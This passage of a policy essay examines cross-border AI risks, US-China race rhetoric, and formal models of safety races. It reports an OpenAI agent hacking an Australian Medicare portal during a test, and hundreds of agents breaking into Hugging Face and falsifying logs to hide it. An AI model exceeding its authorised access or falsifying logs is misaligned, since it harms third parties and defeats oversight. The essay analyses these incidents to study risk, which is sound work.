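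Suppose the United States required American companies to make their models refuse dangerous biological questions, and a company elsewhere published the weights of an equally capable model. Americans who wanted the blocked answers could download the foreign model, and the American rule would mostly inconvenience honest researchers. The same would happen to a Chinese rule if an American company published the weights. Yet both governments have reasons to favour open release.

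Some of this substitution is already happening. In one of the five biological cases, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. It disguised where their requests came from, and its developers set it up to use a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In another case, a researcher in China who was building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude alongside a second model on a private network, which would have kept running after a ban from Anthropic.

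Open weights also do a great deal of good by letting scientists study models closely and protecting small countries from being cut off by the US government. Unfortunately, they also prevent developers from cutting off criminals. The danger depends on what the open models can do. If the best of them cannot help anyone make a weapon, publishing them adds little to this risk, however many people download them.

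### An agent in a Medicare portal

The clearest case of an AI system crossing a border without anyone intending it happened in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, local time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

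The damage was small. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". He also said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites seemed normal. Documents the government released in November suggest otherwise for one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data.

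Those documents also show how slowly the breach was reported. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. By 12 August, almost eight weeks after the breach, OpenAI had recorded it during a review of billions of past test and training runs. It told the Australian authorities on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, three months after the breach happened.

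OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company's chief executive about the delay and about the inbox it had sent the notification to. His government had not noticed the intrusion, and he said an investigation would examine why. The government also set up a taskforce, partly to consider whether anyone had broken the law.

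Australian safety rules for AI products would probably not have prevented this. OpenAI, an overseas company, was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Australia could have protected the website better, and the responsible minister has since asked for the site's data to be moved to a newer system. But Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and depended on the company to tell it what had happened.

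### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, a much larger group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and data shared by developers around the world. VOA, the American broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents were involved during a safety exercise and that they falsified logs to try to hide their activity. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would score them.

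This case is weaker evidence of danger across borders than the Australian one, because the developer and the victim were both American companies. It is more worrying as evidence about control, because the agents acted together and the false logs would have made them harder to catch. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably done it until 20 July, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Governments could therefore have known about the attack for four days before OpenAI identified its own part in it.

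If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials there might well have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. False logs would have made it harder to establish what had happened, and the officials might not have believed an American denial. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country was a likely reason to use it.

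### From a data portal to a catastrophe

The Australian incident meets only half of the definition of loss of control. OpenAI did not intend what the agent did, but there is no sign that the agent resisted being switched off. The company told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of continuing access to the server. The agents at Hugging Face came closer to meeting the definition because they tried to conceal their actions, but OpenAI was able to act against them once it knew.

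Both incidents show that agents can get past barriers their developers relied on, and that a leading company can fail to notice for weeks. A more capable system would presumably make both problems worse, though how much worse is debatable. Neither case shows that an AI system can survive outside its developer's computers, acquire resources over a long period or defeat a determined effort to shut it down. The agents were trying to finish a test or find an answer, and nothing in these accounts suggests a plan to take power.

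People's wider beliefs about AI affect how they interpret such incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes three views: that AI is overhyped ("mirage"), that it is powerful but manageable, like electricity ("normal technology"), and that present systems may lead to ones that people cannot control ("autonomous power"). Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can treat the Medicare breach as a security failure and recommend better supervision, while someone who expects autonomous power will see an early, harmless example of something that could later be disastrous. The breach fits both readings, but an agent that kept operating for weeks while its developer tried to stop it would be much harder to explain as ordinary bad supervision.

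Surveys of experts do not settle how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers asked thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It adds that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction from AI, and that most of the experts who warn of it do not say it is likely. The paper argues that the right to life still obliges states to regulate AI, because under the precautionary principle they should not put off protective measures against an irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain.

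Even if that argument is sound, how much a government should give up for safety depends on how likely extinction is. A ten per cent chance would justify enormous sacrifices, including letting a rival get ahead. If the chance were one in a million, it would be much less clear that a state should accept military inferiority to reduce it. Two governments could therefore accept the same principle and still disagree about nearly every measure, though they would agree that such a catastrophe would spread beyond the country where it began.

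### Weakest-link protection

If three villages share a sea wall and each maintains its own stretch, the water comes in at the lowest point, so a village that builds higher than its neighbours gains nothing from the extra height. Economists call this *weakest-link protection*, meaning that the least careful actor determines everyone's safety. If the three stretches have heights *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, each village's protection is min(*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃).

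Misuse of AI works much like this when attackers can choose between models. Someone whom Claude refuses can try another model, as the users of the rerouting platform did, so strict safeguards at one company achieve little if an equally good model has none. But the other model has to be good enough for the job. If the careful companies are a year ahead of the best unguarded model, their safeguards protect everyone from the newest capabilities for about a year. Governments can use that time to repair software or prepare for disease outbreaks.

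Accidents follow a slightly different rule, because every developer adds to the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that nine developers each run a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an accident that would harm the whole world, and a tenth runs a 5 per cent risk. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 5.9 per cent. If the nine removed their risk entirely, the combined risk would fall only to 5 per cent. If the tenth instead reduced its risk to 0.1 per cent, the combined risk would fall to about 1 per cent. Nearly all of the possible improvement depends on one developer, which may be in a country where the others have no influence.

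This affects what a state should do when it does not know how careful others will be. Suppose each of two states loses 1 by being careful but gains 3 if both are careful. Each ends up with 2 if both are careful and 0 if neither is, while a state that is careful alone loses 1. This is a stag hunt, in which a state should be careful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will be too. If being the only careless state also brought a lead worth more than 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

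Some protection depends on the best effort rather than the worst. When one company finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes a fix, everyone who installs it is safer, even if no other country makes an equal effort. This is a reason for optimism about cybersecurity in particular, provided that companies share what they find.

### What can a state do alone?

The Federation of American Scientists defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the people or systems that might do harm and their capabilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them do it, and consequence is the resulting damage. Even when the threat comes from abroad, a government has a lot of control over its country's vulnerability and some over the consequences, though how much depends on the danger.

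| Danger | Evidence that AI adds to it across borders | What one state can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion | Strong, though the size of AI's contribution is unclear | Repair software, keep backups, detect intrusions | Arrests abroad and safeguards on foreign models |
| State espionage | Strong, though attribution is often uncertain | Defend its networks, retaliate | Restraint by the states that spy |
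| Engineered disease | Weak for novices in 2025, uncertain for newer models | Prepare hospitals and vaccines, supervise its own laboratories | Care by laboratories and AI developers everywhere |
| Small agent incidents | One clear case, with little damage | Secure public systems | Prompt warning from foreign developers |
| Catastrophic loss of control | No direct evidence, only argument and expert opinion | Restrain its own developers | Care by every developer capable of causing it |

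A state can do more on its own about computer crime than about the other dangers. Better defences would have stopped many of the intrusions that Anthropic describes, whoever was behind them, and a state that improves its own security benefits even if its neighbours do nothing. Cooperation would still help, because a gang that is safe from arrest in another country can keep attacking.

Disease is harder to deal with alone. A country can close its borders and develop vaccines, but it will probably suffer badly before either takes effect. Catastrophic loss of control is the extreme case, because if a system could overpower every army, as some people expect of superintelligence, no national defence would be adequate. A state's safety would then depend almost entirely on whether every developer able to build such a system had been careful.

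Cooperation is therefore most necessary where the evidence is weakest. A government can see stolen records and count the victims, but nobody has yet observed the danger that would require it to restrain its frontier developers and trust a rival to do the same. Officials who doubt the danger will see little to gain from an agreement to do this, and may suspect that a rival who proposes one just wants time to catch up.

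## Who describes AI as a race, and is the description accurate?

American officials who suspect that China would use a safety agreement to catch up are assuming that China is in the same race. That assumption is only about nine years old, and most people who hold it are American. They have always called it a race, but they have changed their minds more than once about what the winner would gain.

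### How the prize changed

In 2017 China's State Council published its plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the origin of American fears of losing. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as important as the space race. The same year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China. To keep pace, he said, his company would need billions of dollars of public money. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

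Mark Zuckerberg used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

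The idea gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, published its report. The commission said China's progress "should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more money for research, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In autumn 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in the Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes that speech as the groundwork for the sweeping chip controls of October 2022.

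Before the release of ChatGPT, most people who spoke of a race meant technological leadership in general. Afterwards, senior officials took up the more specific beliefs that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had said, in effect, that every move was meant to keep China from reaching AGI first. In public, Biden gave safety more weight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes his farewell address, in which he warned that AI would bring new threats without safeguards and also insisted that America, "not China", must lead the world in developing it.

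Congress heard much of the same language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. One speaker agreed that something had to be done about AI but warned against adopting the kind of regulation China had. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Seven years earlier, Altman had told officials that China had such a project.

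On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required basic safety reporting from companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the president was right to rescind an order that had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 can hardly have prompted a decision made the day it came out, but Sacks used it afterwards to justify that decision.

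The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) quotes Trump promising at the plan's launch that "America is going to win it". Yet several of his advisers did not share the fear among Biden's officials that the race had a finish line. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan dismissed predictions that AGI was close as harmful and already disproved. For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American hardware and software. Biden's officials had wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Officials have therefore used the word "race" to justify both withholding chips from China and selling them to it.

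By 2026, it was routine to describe AI as a race. Fortune (2026) reports that China came up as a source of anxiety in nearly every session of that March's Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and members of Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users'. Rendall and colleagues note that in August Zuckerberg called for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

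### What the companies were asking for

The fullest account of how companies used this language is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, and three colleagues. One of them wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on the paper. *When the Chips are Down* compares what companies and investors said about China, in advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to government, with what they wanted from the government at the time. It also traces their contracts, donations and ties to officials.

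| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | American firms would fall behind Chinese ones | No new limits on innovation, such as in facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Either America or its adversaries will "own AI" (Palantir); the fastest to bring new technology into war wins (Scale AI) | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring those tests |
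| American Edge Project, funded by Meta, 2025 | Differing state laws would let China surge ahead | No patchwork of state AI laws |
| OpenAI, on the 2025 action plan | American AI must prevail over "CCP-built" AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training |
| Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily | Tighter controls on chip exports |
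| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Chinese competition is fairly clearly relevant to power stations for data centres, but less clearly relevant to who gets paid when a company trains a model on a novel. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was pressing for more military AI, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022.

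There were also personal connections in both administrations. Sacks had been an executive at PayPal with the investor Peter Thiel and had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Biden had a different circle, which included Schmidt and two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both organisations. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses.

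The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, had already made part of this case. It has described industry and national security figures using the race to resist competition and privacy rules. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, it argues that the framing now brings the companies government support as well as protection from regulation.

### Do they mean it?

The evidence that companies talk about a race because it benefits them is strongest for Altman and Zuckerberg. The intelligence official, who was close to the events, thought this was Altman's motive. Zuckerberg's view of China seems to have changed with his business between 2016 and 2018, though he might simply have learned something in those two years. For most of the others, the record shows only that they would benefit if officials believed them, which is true of nearly everyone who lobbies a government,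 including people whose claims are correct.

Some of the people who did most to spread the idea had little to gain from it commercially. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford before he served on Schmidt's commission and then worked on technology policy in the White House, where he helped prepare the chip controls. Those controls cost Nvidia sales, and the company has called export controls misguided. The race narrative's biggest success under Biden therefore hurt one of the richest companies in the industry, which suggests the narrative was not only an industry sales pitch. The Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

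The motives of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, are harder to judge. In 2024 he published a long essay, "Situational Awareness", which argued that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI and called for a trillion-dollar construction programme. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Starting the fund is consistent with cynicism, but also with believing the essay and expecting the construction to happen.

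The argument from self-interest can also be used against anyone. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy*, attributes calls for regulation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a wish to keep new competitors out of the market. If a company is self-interested whether it opposes rules or asks for them, we can learn very little from its interests about whether the rules are good.

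People who want more safety have also used the framing. Navrina Singh, the chief executive of Credo AI, told a conference in Washington that the industry needed tougher safety standards or it would risk losing to China, according to Axios (2025). In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to close loopholes in its chip controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) summarises the paper's two scenarios. In the good one, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. In the bad one, Chinese laboratories draw nearly level and the close contest weakens safety standards everywhere. In support, Anthropic noted that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations.

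The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) says it is hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance" than Anthropic's. Anthropic wants international governance, which would need China's cooperation, yet it also wants to deny China chips and accuses Chinese laboratories of stealing. These aims are in tension, but that isn't evidence of bad faith, because a person could sincerely want both a lead and an agreement, as governments often have with weapons.

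Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says there is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." She means this as a criticism of the lobbying, but it also suggests that officials were already worried about China and that companies learned to appeal to that worry. *When the Chips are Down* makes a good case that firms used race language for their own purposes, and a weaker case that they created the belief in a race. Neither claim establishes whether China is in fact racing, since a warning may be true even if the company giving it stands to profit.

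### Does China want the same thing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out his argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of the story is promoted almost entirely in the West. The race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. He makes the same case with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, where they accept that some rivalry between the US and China is inevitable for now. He is an author of both the company study and the Wire China article, and the phrase "dangerous fiction" is also his, so these should not count as three independent opinions.

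Much of the evidence comes from Chinese government documents. The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting AI into industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing and shrinking population. The country's top economic planning body has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like a single dramatic invention. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of the government's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon and think current methods are probably inadequate for reaching it.

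*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports something similar from a meeting in Tokyo. An AI expert from a leading Chinese university said there was some interest in AGI, but that it did not drive Communist Party policy or the decisions of most investors and local governments. Hundreds of smaller companies were competing to sell useful products, many of them robots. This is a second-hand account from one unnamed person, though it fits the documents.

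I think the critics infer too much from the absence of AGI in China's AI+ plan. AI+ is a plan for adoption, so it would contain little about AGI even if another office were pursuing it. A government that hoped to surprise its rivals would also not announce that it was pursuing AGI. If official silence proves that China is not racing to AGI, then Krishnan's remarks are equally good evidence that the Trump administration is not racing to it either.

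Computing power is better evidence, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state AGI project would probably require. Writing in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke likewise found no sign of heavy investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues still doubted in October 2026 that China was racing.

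The comparison of company spending is less convincing. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese laboratories, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and a fair comparison would include Alibaba, which can fund research from its other businesses. Chinese laboratories may also spend less because they lack the means rather than the desire. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. If that is the main reason, they might spend more on AGI as soon as they could get the chips.

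There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase is cautious, but it puts the subject in the country's main planning document. Williams (2025), in the *Washington Quarterly*, describes Xi Jinping as mobilising the party and the country to outpace the United States in AI, while cities and companies work out how to follow orders from above. Williams is unsure whether this model will work if Washington and its allies can stop technology from reaching China.

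Chinese models are also close behind. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) cites a US Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. This shows that Chinese laboratories can compete, but we can't tell from a small gap what their developers want. A company that only wanted to sell good chatbots would also try to match the best ones. Some of the catching up may be imitation. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models to copy their abilities.

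The evidence fits the claim that the Chinese government is not running a crash programme for AGI. But several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and their government helps them for other reasons, so the evidence does not support the broader claim that only Americans are trying to build it. Companies are also leading the work in the United States, and the two governments may be more alike in this respect than either people who talk of a race or their critics suggest. Historian Niall Ferguson takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describing two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

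### One word for several contests

Whether "race" is accurate depends on which contest the speaker has in mind. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China, including contests to innovate, to bring AI into the economy, to bring it into national security organisations and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. If China wants AI mostly for its factories and the United States wants to sell the world its software, each may be winning the contest it cares about.

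**AGI.** The word "race" fits AGI best if AGI would bring permanent dominance. Arbel and Tokson argue that it would not, because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. A leader that moves faster may even speed up its rivals. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an idea.

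The difficulty for them is AI that improves itself. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and China is eight months behind. American systems would then be about 1.6 times as capable as China's (2 to the power of ⅔), which is useful but not decisive. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month and China stayed eight months behind, the ratio would be 256 (2 to the power of 8). Whether a given lead matters therefore depends on how fast AI capability is growing.

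Arbel and Tokson reply that such growth would soon slow down, because each equal gain in performance has so far required multiplying the computing power, and chips and electricity would run short. They expect the follower to catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. This may well be right, but a leader with a large temporary advantage might act before that happened. Arbel and Tokson say the only lasting way to win would be to use the lead to conquer a rival or cripple its research. They rightly call that an abomination, but this will do little to reassure an official in Washington or Beijing who fears the other side would do it. Such an official sees a race that can be won, and the dispute is over whether AI could let anyone win it.

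**Adoption.** The United States and China can both adopt AI without getting in each other's way. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* argues that spreading AI through firms, schools and government offices will do the most to determine how competitive countries are in the coming decades, and warns Americans not to rely on their lead in frontier AI. Even if this is right, calling adoption a race adds little beyond urgency. China seems to have taken adoption more seriously than the United States has, at least in its official plans.

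**Markets.** Companies win customers from each other, and both governments want their own to come out ahead, but it is much less clear that anyone can win permanently. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few *network effects*, which make a service more valuable as more people use it and help keep companies like Facebook on top. Users switch between models for price, speed or reliability, and the leading laboratories trade places almost monthly. Chips and data centres are probably harder to replace than models, because a country that has built its systems on one supplier's hardware will find it expensive to change. That gives some support to Sacks's idea of winning. Even so, Kahl thinks neither country can achieve true technological dominance (*The Myth of the AI Race*, Foreign Affairs).

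Of the contests over AI, the military one most resembles an arms race in the usual sense, because only relative strength counts, and critics of race language should concede this. But arms races don't normally have winners as running races do. Arbel and Tokson describe military AI as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end. Each side can respond to the other's drones and cyber weapons, and weapons developed in one country have usually spread to others able to build them. Hegseth's claim that speed wins may be true of a particular battle, but it doesn't follow that one country will have won the wider contest by a certain date.

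The action plan treats these contests as one when it says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both economic and military benefits. A reader who agrees that China competes hard for customers and is building military AI can then also conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, for which there is much less evidence. Arbel and Tokson warn that calling AI development a race could make that belief true by setting off a security dilemma that pushes both countries into a race only one of them had thought was happening.

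## What do models of races predict about safety and cooperation?

Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race could start one, which assumes that each government will act on what it expects of the other. Formal models can help show when that would happen by reducing a race to a few quantities, such as the size of the lead or the value of winning, and working out what a rational competitor would do. They can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they show what race framing would have to change to do harm.

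### How a laggard's enmity endangers the leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In the model, several teams, which could be firms or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

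A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*, or how much it dislikes a rival winning safely. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the laggard lets it win, the laggard gets a rival's safe AI with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the laggard must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what winning is worth. The laggard will not undercut the leader as long as

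*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *se* ≤ *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the highest level the leader can choose without the laggard undercutting it is

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

which matches the paper's result. The leader has no reason to choose less, because lower safety would only make its own AI more dangerous. With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
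|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

At an enmity of 0.4, if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can win only by cutting its own to 0.3. Winning would then be worth 0.3, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6), so the laggard gains nothing by winning. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the laggard could have won with 0.4, which is more than the 0.36 it would get from losing.

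In this derivation, the leader's safety is limited by how much the laggard would risk to stop it from winning, and the leader's own enmity does not appear. This is an inference from the model, since Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and leave unequal enmities to later work. If it is right, a leading state that antagonises its rival makes itself less safe. As the laggard's enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the value of the race to the leader falls from 1 to 0.25, although the technology and the lead stay the same.

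The leader could try to reduce the risk by getting further ahead. At an enmity of 0.8, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the risk from 75 to 50 per cent. But a measure that increases the lead may also increase enmity, and the risk depends only on the ratio between them. If chip controls raised America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the risk would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a government's enmity on this scale.

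Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. The teams in their model cannot do any of this, because they choose a safety level once and cannot make agreements or respond to what a rival does later.

### Is it safer not to know how the rival is doing?

The model's most surprising result is that risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and about 42 per cent if both know everything. This is because a team can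 tell whether cutting corners would change the result only if it has some idea where it stands, and one that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much safety it would need to give up.

Complete ignorance is always the safest case in this model, but either of the other two can be the riskiest. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the risk is about 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if all capabilities are public. More teams usually increase the risk. At an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 per cent when capabilities are public. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because adding teams then makes it more likely that the winner had no need to skimp on safety.

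If this result applied to governments, it would be an argument against inspections and published test results. But the teams in this model can use information only to decide how many precautions to drop. Competitors who can respond to each other over time can also use it to discourage cheating, which is why later models often reach the opposite conclusion.

Two of the later models are about states. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety in an international race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race to deploy a risky technology over time, in which competitors can learn more by waiting. A laggard has to decide both whether and when to gamble, since gambling now means giving up what it would have learned.

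### When would a state gain by stopping?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. They model two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent chance that its AI causes a catastrophe if it wins.

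A safe win is worth 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage, *W*, includes hostility between the states as well as the military value of being first. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be far greater than 1. Luck partly determines who wins, so even a state that is behind has a chance.

For two equally matched states, with *W* at 1 and little luck, the model gives two thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe. Below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, each state races whatever the other does. Above about 8.9 times that value, each pauses even if the other races. Between the thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust".

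When the states are unequal, the model has another possible outcome, called "Subversion", in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the front-runner has a lead of 0.2 and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. The front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states pause, and it prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard has only a 12 per cent chance if both pause, but racing while the front-runner pauses raises this to 38 per cent. Because losing safely is worth nothing to the laggard, it races despite the risk of catastrophe. If losing safely were worth slightly more than a third as much as winning, the laggard would pause as well.

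In this model, restraint by the leader does not always produce restraint in the laggard, but making defeat more tolerable can. The leader could do this by promising to share the benefits of AI, if the laggard believed the promise. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two states are nearly level, and they cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager for the same point.

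The size of *C* matters most here, and in practice that means how large governments think it is. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. They cite a March 2023 open letter, signed by over 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause; President Biden's executive order on AI; and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, and a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without being willing to give up much to avoid a catastrophe.

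There are other reasons for caution. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers, the paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins safely in the end, so the model does not cover a moratorium that leaves everyone without superintelligence. A front-runner would presumably like a pause less if the pause postponed victory indefinitely. The model also assumes that a state can really pause, and does not include how the other would check.

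### When racing and pacing are both stable

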